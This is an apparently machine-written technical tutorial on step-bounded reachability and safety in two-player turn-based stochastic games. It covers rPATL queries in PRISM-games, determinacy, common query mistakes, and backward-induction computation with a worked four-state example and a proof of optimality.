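# Step-bounded reachability and safety in two-player stochastic games: computing and using probability bounds against an adversary

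## The game, the two players and the step limit

A turn-based stochastic game is a mathematical model of two players who act one at a time in a partly random system. The system has a finite set of states, each belonging to one player. The owner of the current state picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Computer scientists and engineers use these games when a component they design, such as a robot's control program or a communication protocol, has to work alongside something they do not control, such as an attacker, a human operator or another firm's software. The designer chooses the behaviour of one player, called the controller, and the opposing player is called the adversary.

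Step-bounded analysis concerns what can happen in such a game within a fixed number of moves, the step limit k. In a typical problem, the controller tries to reach a target state within 20 moves and the adversary tries to prevent this. The guaranteed value is the highest probability of success that the controller can secure whatever the adversary does.

### States, actions and an example

The game has a finite set S of states, each owned by either the controller or the adversary. Every state has a finite, non-empty set of available actions. A transition function P gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ when the owner of s takes action a (notation from Parker, 2023, *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*). For each state s and available action a, these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′. If only one player ever has more than one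 action to choose from, the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker facing chance.

Two players are enough even for systems with many parts. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues define the game for any number of players. For each question, they then put the players on whose behalf it is asked on one side and everyone else on the other.

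The following small game has four states.

| State | Owner | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | controller | fast | g with 0.6, u with 0.4 |
| s0 (start) | controller | careful | c with 1 |
| c | adversary | strike | g with 0.7, u with 0.3 |
| c | adversary | stall | s0 with 0.9, g with 0.1 |
| g (goal) | none needed | – | g with 1 |
| u (unsafe) | none needed | – | u with 1 |

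The states g and u are absorbing, so play that enters either one stays there. The action fast moves play immediately to g or u, at random. The action careful uses one step and gives the adversary the next move. The adversary can then strike, which also moves play to g or u but with better odds for the controller than fast, or stall, which usually returns play to the start with two steps used.

Each move by either player counts as one step, so careful followed by stall uses two. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) represents the same games with separate states for chance, which alternate with the players' states along every path. Each move then takes two transitions, so a step limit doubles when converted to that notation and halves when converted back.

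### Strategies

A path is a sequence of states and actions that the game allows, such as s0, careful, c, stall, s0. A history is the finite path that has led to the current state. For each history that ends in one of a player's states, the player's strategy gives a probability distribution over the available actions, so the choice may depend on the whole history and may be random. A deterministic strategy always gives a single action probability 1.

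Many useful strategies ignore most of the history. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, so in the example the controller has just two deterministic ones, "always fast" and "always careful". A step-dependent strategy depends on the current state and the number of steps left. An example is "careful if at least three steps are left, otherwise fast". Moving fast near the deadline makes sense because a careful move with one step left cannot reach g in time. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, call such a strategy a Markov strategy and describe its memory as a clock that advances once per round. Their clock counts steps taken rather than steps left, but for a fixed k each number determines the other.

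In the example, play that starts in s0 can return there only by careful followed by stall. The length of a history therefore determines the whole history, and a step-dependent strategy can do whatever a fully history-dependent one can. Larger games lack this property, because two different histories of equal length can end in the same state.

The players have many more strategies when their choices can depend on the step. With k = 20, the controller may have to decide up to ten times in s0, and the adversary up to ten times in c. Each player therefore has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic step-dependent strategies, which makes over a million pairs, compared with four pairs of memoryless deterministic strategies.

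### The probability of a path

Once both players have fixed their strategies, play is an ordinary random process. The probability of a finite path is a product with two factors for each move: the probability that the owner's strategy picks the action, and the probability that the action leads to the next state on the path.

Take the controller's strategy "careful on the first visit to s0, fast on the second" and let the adversary always stall. One possible path is

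s0 → careful → c → stall → s0 → fast → g.

Both strategies are deterministic, so each choice of action contributes a factor of 1. Careful leads to c with probability 1, stall leads back to s0 with probability 0.9, and fast leads to g with probability 0.6. The path takes three steps and has probability 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the controller tossed a fair coin between its two actions at every visit, the choices of careful and fast would each contribute a factor of 0.5, and the same path would have probability 0.135.

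The probability of a set of paths is the sum over its members. Against the stalling adversary, the first of these controller strategies produces just three paths before play settles in an absorbing state:

- s0, c, g, with probability 0.1, after two steps;
- s0, c, s0, g, with probability 0.54, after three steps;
- s0, c, s0, u, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, after three steps.

These probabilities add up to 1. Paths are infinite in general, and assigning probabilities to sets of infinite paths takes some measure theory. Kiefer and colleagues describe how to assign probabilities first to the sets of all continuations of a given finite history, and then extend them to more complicated sets. An event with a step limit needs only the first stage, because whether it occurs is settled after k moves and a finite game has finitely many paths of k moves. The event's probability is the sum of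 the probabilities of the k-move paths on which it occurs.

### Three events with a deadline

Bounded reachability, written F≤k target, is the event that play visits a target state within k steps. The starting position counts as step 0, so a path that begins in the target satisfies the event for every k. Bounded safety, written G≤k safe, is the event that play visits no unsafe state within k steps. It is the complement of reaching an unsafe state within k steps, so if reaching one has probability p, bounded safety has probability 1 − p.

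Reach-avoid combines reachability and safety. Play must reach the target within k steps without first entering an unsafe state. Verification tools state such requirements in temporal logic, where the bounded "until" operator expresses this one as (not unsafe) U≤k target. Chen and colleagues define the formula to hold when the state at some step i ≤ k is in the target and every earlier state satisfies the first condition, here "not unsafe".

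For the pair of strategies above, reachability and safety come apart and then meet again as the limit grows.

| Step limit k | Probability of F≤k g | Probability of G≤k (not u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

After two steps, the system is certainly safe but has probably not reached its target. The probabilities of safety and of reaching the target differ by 0.9, which is the probability that play is back in s0 and still undecided. By the third step the outcome is always decided, so the two probabilities are equal.

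In this game, the reach-avoid probability equals the reachability probability, because u is absorbing and so no path to g passes through it. If u instead had a single action, repair, that led back to s0 with probability 1, a controller that always played fast would reach g within three steps with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.84. The reach-avoid probability would still be 0.6, because the extra 0.24 would come entirely from paths through the unsafe state. The reach-avoid probability is the relevant one for a system in which even one accident is unacceptable.

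### Why the opponent has to be a player

A designer who simulates a plausible opponent instead of using game theory, and measures how often the controller succeeds, may choose an action that a real adversary can exploit. In the example, suppose the step limit is 2 and past records suggest an adversary who strikes 95 times in 100 and stalls otherwise. Against that opponent, careful leads to g in time with probability 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67, which beats the 0.6 of fast, so the designer chooses careful. An adversary who notices this and stalls every time lowers the probability to 0.1. The adversary could not have lowered the 0.6 of fast, because fast ends play before the adversary moves.

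A million simulation runs would estimate the 0.67 more precisely, but that figure describes one opponent, and the designer wanted a statement about all of them. It is also hard to guess in advance which opponent is worst, because that depends on the objective. Strike is the adversary's only way of sending play straight to u, and it is the worse action for safety within two steps: after careful, the system stays safe with probability 0.7 against strike and 1 against stall. For reaching g within two steps, stall is worse, with a probability of 0.1 compared with 0.7 against strike.

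Chen and colleagues found something similar in a realistic system, a published scheme for managing electricity demand in a microgrid, which is a neighbourhood that meets its demand from local sources such as wind and solar power. Households submit loads through a shared manager, and the scheme depends on their cooperation. Researchers usually study such schemes by simulation, but Chen and colleagues modelled the households as players free to depart from the scheme. They found that users may have a strong incentive to do so, and they proposed a modification to remove it. An adversary in the technical sense is whatever the designer cannot control and does not want to make assumptions about, so it may be merely selfish, as these households were, rather than malicious.

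If the 95 per cent figure is trustworthy and the opponent will not adapt, worst-case analysis discards useful information, and it is better to model the opponent's behaviour as random. State c then becomes a random state that leads to g with probability 0.67, to u with probability 0.285 and back to s0 with probability 0.045, and the game becomes an MDP. The resulting probability is higher, but it holds only as long as the opponent keeps behaving the same way.

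### Why there is a step limit

Many requirements include a deadline. In Kwiatkowska's example, the maximum probability that an airbag fails to deploy within 0.02 seconds should be at most 10⁻¹⁰. Chen and colleagues mention a network protocol in which two nodes should be able to ensure termination within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever two other nodes do. The limit can also be the length of a mission. A drone, for example, has to stay out of restricted airspace only until its battery runs down. To turn seconds into steps, the modeller needs to know how long a move lasts. At half a second per move, 45 seconds is 90 steps.

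A guarantee without a deadline can be nearly useless in practice. Suppose that in the example the controller always plays careful and the adversary always stalls. Each round of two steps then reaches g with probability 0.1, and play never enters u, so the probability of eventually reaching g is 1. But the probability of reaching g within 20 steps is only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and it doesn't pass 0.95 until step 58.

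### Origins

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the general model, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's players choose simultaneously in each state, and the turn-based game is the special case in which only one of them has a choice at a time. Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) studied a simpler turn-based version, the simple stochastic game. A token moves along a graph whose vertices belong to a maximising player, a minimising player or chance, until it reaches one of two sinks, one winning for each player. Condon showed that deciding whether the maximising player wins with probability above 1/2 is in both NP and co-NP, which means that a "yes" and a "no" each have a short proof. The example is a game of this kind, with g and u as the sinks, except that Condon's chance vertices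 choose evenly among their neighbours. Odds of 0.6 to 0.4 can be imitated with five intermediate vertices, three leading to g and two to u. This leaves the chance of winning unchanged but adds steps, so results about simple stochastic games do not automatically carry over to games with a step limit.

The deadlines came from temporal logic, which computer scientists extended in the 1990s with probabilities and time bounds, so that a formula could require, for instance, a response within two seconds in at least 98 per cent of cases. The best-known of these extended logics, PCTL, applied at first to Markov chains, which are random processes in which nobody makes choices. In the conference version of their paper on competitive systems, Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2012) combined PCTL with ATL, a logic about what groups of players can bring about. The resulting logic, rPATL, has a coalition operator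 ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ that names the players for whom the probability is optimised. The formula ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩P≥0.75[F≤5 goal], an example from *PRISM-games* by Chen, Forejt and colleagues, means that players 1 and 2 have a joint strategy that reaches a goal state within 5 steps with probability at least 0.75, whatever the other players do.

The software PRISM-games checks such formulas. It extends PRISM, an established tool for verifying probabilistic systems. The PRISM developers released PRISM-games in February 2012 and presented it at a conference in March 2013. Version 3.2.2 followed in January 2026.

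## Writing the query: who maximises, who minimises, and what is counted

The probability of reaching g within 3 steps depends on what both players do, so a query must specify whether each player tries to maximise or minimise it. There are four combinations, each with its own optimal value.

### Four optimal values of one event

For play that starts in s0 of the example game, the values are as follows. The next section shows how to compute them.

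| Controller | Adversary | Value for F≤3 g | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises | maximises | 0.70 | the most that any pair of strategies can achieve |
| maximises | minimises | 0.64 | the guaranteed value |
| minimises | maximises | 0.60 | the lowest level to which the controller can hold the event while the adversary promotes it |
| minimises | minimises | 0.10 | the least that any pair of strategies can produce |

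Both players have the same goal in the queries that give 0.70 and 0.10, so the game behaves like an MDP in which one decision-maker controls every state. The highest achievable probability is 0.70, so a requirement of 0.75 within 3 steps cannot be met even with the adversary's help, and the designer would have to change the system or the deadline. The probability is at least 0.10 under every controller, including a badly programmed or hijacked one.

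A designer who wants play to reach g needs the 0.64. This is 0.06 below the ceiling, and the adversary's cooperation would add that difference. A designer who wants to keep play away from g, for example because g represents a crash or a leak, needs the 0.60. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) calls the four numbers extremal game values and labels each with a pair of signs, from ++ to −−.

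Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2019), in *Verification and Control of Turn-Based Probabilistic Real-Time Games*, analysed a protocol in which an originator O sends information to a recipient R so that neither can later deny having taken part. O may wait between 2 and 9 time units before each message, and R between 1 and 5 before acknowledging it. The paper plots the probability of successful completion by time T when both players try to finish, when only O does, when only R does, and when neither does. Both players had some control over the completion time, and O had more because O can delay longer. Earlier models of the protocol had a single decision-maker, so they could supply only the two cases without conflict. In versions where R cheats, O could not lower the probability that R obtains the information, but could to some extent make R wait longer for it, which a query without a time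 limit would not show.

### The interval for a controller already fixed

All four values let the controller's strategy vary. A designer who has already built a controller has a different problem. Its strategy σ is now part of the system, only the adversary still has choices, and the game has become an MDP. For an event E, the controller then has an interval with these two ends, where τ ranges over all the adversary's strategies:

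- lower end: the minimum over τ of the probability of E under σ and τ;
- upper end: the maximum over τ of the same probability.

If the controller plays careful first and fast on returning to s0, the probability of reaching g within 3 steps is between 0.64 and 0.70.

If E is desirable, the lower end of the interval is the guaranteed minimum probability. No adversary strategy can push the probability below it, and at least one reaches it, so no higher guarantee is possible. The adversary can produce any probability in the interval by randomising, and the model does not make the middle more likely than the ends, so this is not a statistical confidence interval.

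The upper end still helps the designer reject controllers. If a requirement lies above it, the controller fails the requirement against every adversary, so the designer need not argue about how hostile the opponent will be. The distance between the ends measures how much the probability depends on the adversary, and it is zero for "always fast". The upper end also helps check the model, because a system that reaches its goal clearly more often than the upper end allows does not match the game. When E is harmful, the ends exchange roles and the upper end becomes the guaranteed limit on the risk.

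The four optimal values are the extremes of these ends as σ varies. The highest lower end is 0.64, the highest upper end is 0.70, the lowest lower end is 0.10, and the lowest upper end is 0.60. In this game one controller has both 0.64 and 0.70 as its ends, but in other games the controller with the best guarantee may differ from the one that does best with help. A report that gives "0.64 to 0.70" should therefore state whether the range belongs to one controller or comes from two separate optimisations. In *MeGARA* (2014), the second player represents detail lost in simplifying a model, and a range of the second kind brackets the maximum probability in the original model.

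### Writing the query in rPATL

The logic rPATL has path formulas, which are true or false of a path, and state formulas, which are true or false in a state. The path formulas are built from three operators:

- X φ: the next state satisfies φ;
- φ₁ U≤k φ₂: the bounded "until" already used for reach-avoid, with any state formulas in place of "not unsafe" and the target;
- φ₁ U φ₂: the same without a step limit.

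Bounded reachability F≤k φ is short for true U≤k φ. State formulas include labels such as g, their negations and conjunctions, and the threshold form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q[ψ]. Here ψ is a path formula, and the comparison can also be >, ≤ or <. The logic also has an operator for expected costs and rewards.

As Chen and colleagues define it, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] is true in a state if the coalition C has a strategy σ such that, for every strategy τ of the other players, ψ has probability at least q. A single σ has to work against every τ. The numerical forms return the best achievable probability instead of a verdict:

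- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmax=?[ψ] is the maximum over σ of the minimum over τ;
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmin=?[ψ] is the minimum over σ of the maximum over τ.

The subscript gives the coalition's aim, and the remaining players have the opposite one. In the example, ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩Pmax=?[F≤3 g] is 0.64, so ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩P≥0.64[F≤3 g] is true in s0 and ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩P≥0.65[F≤3 g] is false. For thresholds of the form ≤ q, Pmin is compared with q.

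This shortcut from values to thresholds relies on optimal strategies that attain the value. Such strategies always exist in a finite turn-based game with a step limit, but the shortcut can fail when players move simultaneously. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) gives a game without a deadline in which a player can guarantee reaching a target with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1. The value is therefore 1, but the formula with threshold P≥1 is false.

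In PCTL, the older logic for systems without opposing players, P≥q[ψ] holds in an MDP if every strategy gives ψ probability at least q. *On Verification and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems at Runtime* (Ujma, 2015) separates this model-checking problem from controller synthesis, which requires only that some strategy does so. If one decision-maker owned every state of the example, "at least 0.5 within 3 steps" would fail under model checking, because the minimum probability is 0.10, but succeed under synthesis, because the maximum is 0.70. The coalition operator combines the two by requiring that some strategy for C meets the bound against every strategy of the other players.

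**Nesting.** A state formula may appear inside another formula's path formula. A model checker works from the inside out: it finds the set of states that satisfy the inner formula and then treats that set as an ordinary label. Take the inner formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩P≥0.6[F≤1 g]. It is true in s0, where fast succeeds with probability 0.6, and in g. It is false in c, where the adversary can stall, and in u. Now evaluate

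⟨⟨controller⟩⟩P≥0.7[F≤1 ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩P≥0.6[F≤1 g]]

in c. Striking leads to g with probability 0.7, and stalling leads to s0 or g with certainty. The worst case is 0.7, so the whole formula is true.

When play arrives, the inner step limit restarts and the players choose new inner strategies. The two thresholds do not combine into one probability of reaching g. Their product is 0.42, but the guaranteed value of reaching g from c within 2 steps is 0.64. Nesting suits requirements about the quality of intermediate states, such as staying where recovery is still possible.

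Some versions of the logic omit the step limit. For simplicity, Chen and colleagues leave bounded until out of rPATL*, their extension with richer path formulas. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025) also omits it, and notes that adding it would not make model checking more complex.

### Safety as reachability of the unsafe states

Bounded safety is the complement of reaching an unsafe state, so for any fixed pair of strategies

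P(G≤k safe) = 1 − P(F≤k unsafe).

Subtracting from 1 reverses every comparison. The strategy that maximises the probability of safety is the one that minimises the probability of reaching the unsafe set, and an adversary who minimises safety maximises unsafe reachability. Minimum and maximum therefore swap for both players, while each player keeps the same intention:

⟨⟨controller⟩⟩Pmax=?[G≤k safe] = 1 − ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩Pmin=?[F≤k unsafe].

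In the example with k = 3, the controller can keep the probability of entering u to at most 0.30 against an adversary trying to reach it, so the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.70. If both players avoid u, the probability of entering it is 0 and the probability of safety is 1. The same rule converts thresholds, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q[G≤k safe] is equivalent to ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≤1−q[F≤k unsafe]. For example, a safety probability of at least 0.99 corresponds to a probability of at most 0.01 for the unsafe event, with the same coalition.

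For a reach-avoid objective, 1 minus the probability of success is generally not the probability of an accident, because it also includes the probability of paths that stay safe but do not reach the target within the step bound.

### Determinacy

Suppose the controller has to announce its strategy and the adversary may then pick the best reply. The controller secures max over σ of min over τ. If the adversary has to announce first, the controller gets min over τ of max over σ. Replying to a known strategy cannot hurt, so the second quantity is at least as large as the first. Determinacy is the statement that they are equal:

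max over σ of min over τ of P(E) = min over τ of max over σ of P(E).

Chen and colleagues obtain the equality from a general theorem about stochastic games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With a step limit, it also follows from the backward computation in the next section. The equality holds for all the events discussed here, in finite turn-based games where both players observe the whole history. It does not hold in some other models. For example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that timed games with simultaneous moves are not determined for expected costs of reaching a target.

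Both sides of the equation are 0.64 in the example. The right-hand side is easy to confuse with the 0.60 in the first table because people call both "min-max". On both sides of the equation, the controller maximises and the adversary minimises, and the sides differ only in which player commits first. The 0.60 comes from a game in which the controller minimises and the adversary maximises.

Determinacy makes half of the possible queries redundant. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, state the rule that a coalition's Pmax equals the Pmin of everyone outside it. For F≤3 g from s0, eight queries give four values:

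| Value | Query | Equivalent query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | ⟨⟨controller, adversary⟩⟩Pmax=? | ⟨⟨⟩⟩Pmin=? |
| 0.64 | ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩Pmax=? | ⟨⟨adversary⟩⟩Pmin=? |
| 0.60 | ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩Pmin=? | ⟨⟨adversary⟩⟩Pmax=? |
| 0.10 | ⟨⟨controller, adversary⟩⟩Pmin=? | ⟨⟨⟩⟩Pmax=? |

If the coalition is empty, written ⟨⟨⟩⟩, every player tries to minimise the probability, so Pmax is the minimum over all players' strategies.

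Determinacy also gives an engineer a concrete attack to study when a requirement fails. If ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩P≥0.65[F≤3 g] is false, the definition guarantees only that each controller strategy has some adversary strategy that defeats it. By determinacy, one adversary strategy defeats them all, so ⟨⟨adversary⟩⟩P<0.65[F≤3 g] is true. Here that strategy is to stall every time, which keeps the probability of reaching g within three steps at 0.64 or less whatever the controller does.

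### Common mistakes

Mistakenly adding the adversary to the coalition raises the result from 0.64, which the controller can guarantee, to 0.70, which requires the adversary's cooperation. PRISM-games accepts players' names or their numbers, and the numbers follow the order in which the model file lists the players. If someone reorders the file, the query ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Pmax=? can change without warning from the controller's value to the adversary's, here 0.60. A comma joins players into one coalition, while a colon separates coalitions with their own goals and calls for an equilibrium between them.

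**Pmin taken for the adversary's minimum.** Someone who wants the worst case may write ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩Pmin=?[F≤3 g] because they think of the adversary as the minimiser. That query instead makes the controller minimise the probability of reaching its own goal, and it returns 0.60. Even PRISM's *Property Specification* page contains similar slips. One comment describes the maximum probability that players can guarantee, but the formula below it uses Pmin=?. Another comment names players p1 and p2, but the coalition in the formula below it is p1 and p3.

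An error of 0.04 is hard to notice in a large model. Limiting the query to one step exposes it, because only the player who owns the starting state then has a choice. Running the query once from a controller state and once from an adversary state shows whether each player is maximising or minimising.

| Query for F≤1 g | From s0 | From c |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩Pmax=? | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ⟨⟨controller, adversary⟩⟩Pmax=? | 0.6 | 0.7 |
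| ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩Pmin=? | 0 | 0.7 |
| ⟨⟨controller, adversary⟩⟩Pmin=? | 0 | 0.1 |

**An older meaning of "adversary".** In much of the MDP literature, an adversary is whatever resolves all the choices in the model, including the controller's. Ujma lists "controller", "adversary" and "policy" as synonyms for a strategy, and the PRISM manual page *The P operator* mentions the same usage. Under this meaning, "the minimum probability over all adversaries" would be 0.10 for the example, because the minimum is also taken over the controller's choices. If a worst-case probability looks absurdly low, or does not improve when the controller gains a better action, this usage is often the cause.

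**Mistaking moves for rounds.** If each player moves once per round, three rounds are six moves. The guaranteed probability of reaching g is 0.64 within three moves and 0.676 within six. Too small a limit understates reachability and, more dangerously, overstates safety. The same problem arises in models where chance has its own states, because random draws also count as steps. In a doctoral thesis, Simaitis analyses a game in which two agents try to complete a task while a third can idle. The two can guarantee completion with probability 0.5 within five steps and with probability 1 if there is no limit. If the third agent idles, one of the five steps on the path that finishes in time is the random draw between ending and restarting, so not all five steps are decisions.

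PRISM writes "within k steps" as F<=k and "at exactly step k" as F=k. Both give the same result in the example because play that reaches g stays there. Suppose instead that g had a single action leading back to s0, and that the controller always played fast. Play would visit g within 2 steps with probability 0.6, but be in g at exactly step 2 with probability 0. The optimal value of F<=k never falls as k grows, so a dip in its graph is a sign that the query used F=k.

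A related error is to subtract successive optimal values to find the probability of arriving on a given move. The guaranteed value is 0.60 for k = 2 and 0.64 for k = 3, but these values come from different strategies, so their difference of 0.04 is not the probability of arriving on the third move. Under the play that yields 0.64, that probability is 0.54.

**Safety in place of reach-avoid.** If the system has to arrive, the query should be (not u) U≤k g, because a controller can often satisfy a safety query by putting off anything risky. In the example, the optimal controller for G≤3 (not u) always plays careful and guarantees 0.70, which looks better than the reach-avoid value of 0.64. But against a stalling adversary, it reaches g within 3 steps with probability only 0.1. A sign of this mistake is that simulated runs of the controller have no accidents but rarely finish.

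Bounded until places no condition on what happens after arrival at the target, so a robot that must remain safe for the rest of its mission needs a query that also covers those later steps. If the robot need not arrive but must stay safe until it does, PRISM's "weak until" operator W fits, because it also accepts paths that stay safe and never reach the target.

### Limits on cost or elapsed time

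A step limit counts every move as one unit. Chen and colleagues generalise this by giving each state a non-negative cost and counting a path as successful only if it reaches the target before the total exceeds a budget x. If the target has cost 0 and every other state has cost 1, this is the ordinary step limit. If s0 has cost 1 and every other state has cost 0, only the controller's moves count, and a budget of 2 gives a guaranteed value of 0.64 for reaching g. Their definition includes the target's own cost but their recursion does not, so it is safest to set that cost to 0.

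A budget of this kind differs from a limit on expected cost. An average of 100 units allows some runs to use thousands, whereas the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P>0.9[true U≤100 success], with the limit now measured in cost, requires more than nine runs in ten to succeed on 100 units or less. A cost limit does not necessarily limit the number of steps, because play can go round a zero-cost cycle of states any number of times within the budget. If a modeller attaches costs to actions by inserting extra states, those states use up steps, which affects any step-limited query on the same model.

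To account for elapsed time, the timed games of Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker let a player choose both an action and how long to wait before taking it, so ten moves may take two seconds or two hours. Adding the elapsed time to the model reduces a time-limited query to ordinary reachability. Clocks that take only whole-number values then give the same optimal probabilities as continuous ones, provided that the model's timing conditions use ≤ and ≥ rather than strict inequalities and never compare one clock with another. The analysis also excludes strategies under which time stops advancing, since a player could otherwise prevent a deadline from arriving.

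## Computing the values and the strategies backward from the deadline

With no steps left, play has either reached the target or failed. With one step left, the owner of the current state only has to compare actions by their probability of leading directly to the target. With two steps left, the owner can compare actions using the one-step values, and the same reasoning extends back to the first move. This method, called backward induction, computes the guaranteed value and an optimal strategy for each player in one pass.

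### The recursion

The recursion produces a number Vⱼ(s) for each state s and each number j of steps left. Suppose that the controller wants to reach a target state without first entering an unsafe one. At the deadline, V₀(s) is 1 if s is a target state and 0 otherwise. For j ≥ 1:

- Vⱼ(s) = 1 if s is a target state;
- Vⱼ(s) = 0 if s is unsafe and not a target state;
- otherwise, Vⱼ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vⱼ₋₁(s′) if the controller owns s;
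- otherwise, Vⱼ(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vⱼ₋₁(s′) if the adversary owns s.

The sum runs over all next states s′. It is the probability of success when the owner takes action a and both players choose optimally afterwards. As a program, with T for the set of target states and U for the set of unsafe states:

```
for each state s:
    V[0][s] = 1 if s is in T, otherwise 0

for j = 1 to k:
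    for each state s:
        if s is in T:        V[j][s] = 1
        else if s is in U:   V[j][s] = 0
        else:
            for each action a available in s:
                Q[a] = sum over s' of P(s, a, s') * V[j-1][s']
            if the controller owns s:
                choice[j][s] = an action with the largest Q
            else:
                choice[j][s] = an action with the smallest Q
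            V[j][s] = Q[choice[j][s]]

return V and choice
```

Chen and colleagues give the same recursion for the bounded "until" operator, and they also test for the target first. A state that is both target and unsafe therefore counts as a success, which fits the definition of "until" because the operator restricts only the states before arrival. Plain bounded reachability omits the test for unsafe states. Without that test, V₃(s0) is 0.84 in the variant of the example where u has a repair action. Keeping the value of u at 0 lowers V₃(s0) to 0.64.

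Each round must use the finished values of the previous round. Overwriting a single list to save memory introduces an error. In the example's first round, the program would set s0 to 0.6 and then use that value to compute c's value with one step left, getting min(0.7, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.64 instead of the correct 0.1. In the second round, s0 would then get 0.64 instead of 0.6, so the program would report a higher probability than the controller can guarantee within two steps.

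With a step limit, k rounds give the value itself, so *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) classes the computation as exact. The program may stop sooner if one round leaves the values of all states unchanged, because every later round would repeat them. One unchanged state is not enough, since in the example V₁ and V₂ agree at s0 but V₃ is higher. A query without a deadline needs a stopping rule, because the Vⱼ only approach its value as j grows.

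### The example worked out

In the example, g always has value 1 and u always has value 0. Fast has value 0.6 and strike has value 0.7 whenever at least one step is left, because both end play immediately. Only the values of careful and stall depend on how many steps are left.

| Steps left j | careful | Vⱼ(s0) | Choice in s0 | stall | Vⱼ(c) | Choice in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | – | 0 | – |
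| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | fast | 0.1 | 0.1 | stall |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | fast | 0.64 | 0.64 | stall |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | careful | 0.64 | 0.64 | stall |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | careful | 0.676 | 0.676 | stall |
| 5 | 0.676 | 0.676 | careful | 0.676 | 0.676 | stall |
| 6 | 0.676 | 0.676 | careful | 0.7084 | 0.7 | strike |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | careful | 0.7084 | 0.7 | strike |

Each entry for careful is the value of c from the row above. Each entry for stall is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the value of s0 from the row above, so in row 4 it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.676.

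The controller plays fast with one or two steps left and careful with three or more, because after playing careful it must still have a move left if the adversary stalls.

The adversary changes its choice too. Stalling gives the controller a 0.1 chance of immediate success and otherwise sends play back to s0. If v is the value of s0 when play returns there, stalling beats striking only if 0.1 + 0.9v < 0.7, that is, if v < 2/3. With up to five steps left at c, v is at most 0.64, so stalling is better. With six left, play would return to s0 with five left, where the value is 0.676, so striking is better.

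For k = 5, optimal play is therefore careful, stall, careful, stall, fast, unless play reaches g earlier. The probability of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.676. For k = 7, the adversary strikes at its first opportunity and play ends after two moves. Row 8 repeats row 7, so the guaranteed value stays at 0.7 for every larger k.

The same program computes the other three optimal values from the previous section if it takes the maximum or minimum in each player's states according to that player's aim.

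### Proof that these are the guaranteed values

The players may use any strategies, including random ones that depend on the whole history, whereas the program considers one action at a time. It still finds the best probability that the controller can secure. The proof compares arbitrary strategies with the two that the program records. Let σ* be the controller's recorded strategy, which takes choice[j][s] in state s with j steps left, and let τ* be the adversary's. Two statements hold for every state s and every j:

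- (A) Against every adversary strategy, σ* succeeds from s within j steps with probability at least Vⱼ(s).
- (B) Against τ*, no controller strategy succeeds from s within j steps with probability greater than Vⱼ(s).

The proof of (A) is by induction on j. When j = 0, success means already being in a target state, so its probability is V₀(s). In target and unsafe states the outcome is already settled, so the values 1 and 0, respectively, are correct for every j.

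Now suppose (A) holds for j − 1 steps. Let s be any other state with j steps left, and let τ be any adversary strategy. If the controller owns s, then under σ* it takes an action a with the largest sum, and play moves to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). From there, the controller continues with σ*, and the adversary continues with the part of τ that applies after this first move. That part is an adversary strategy for the shorter game, so by assumption the probability of success from s′ is at least Vⱼ₋₁(s′). Averaging over s′ shows that the probability of success from s is at least Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vⱼ₋₁(s′), which equals Vⱼ(s).

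If the adversary owns s, the same argument shows that each action a leads to success with probability at least Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vⱼ₋₁(s′). The smallest of these sums is Vⱼ(s), so the success probability is at least Vⱼ(s) for every action. If the adversary chooses at random, the success probability is an average of the probabilities for the individual actions, so it is also at least Vⱼ(s). This proves (A). Exchanging the players and reversing the inequalities proves (B).

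The assumption has to cover all adversary strategies, not just step-dependent ones, because the continuation of τ may depend on what happened in the first move.

Writing P(σ, τ) for the probability of success from s within k steps, the two statements give a chain of inequalities:

Vₖ(s) ≤ min over τ of P(σ*, τ) ≤ max over σ of min over τ of P(σ, τ) ≤ min over τ of max over σ of P(σ, τ) ≤ max over σ of P(σ, τ*) ≤ Vₖ(s).

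The first inequality is (A) and the last is (B). The middle one holds because a player who knows the opponent's strategy before choosing can do at least as well as one who must choose first. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, all its terms are equal. The program's output is therefore the guaranteed value, and the game is determined because the two middle terms are equal. Both σ* and τ* are optimal, so neither player can gain by randomising or by remembering more than the state and the number of steps left.

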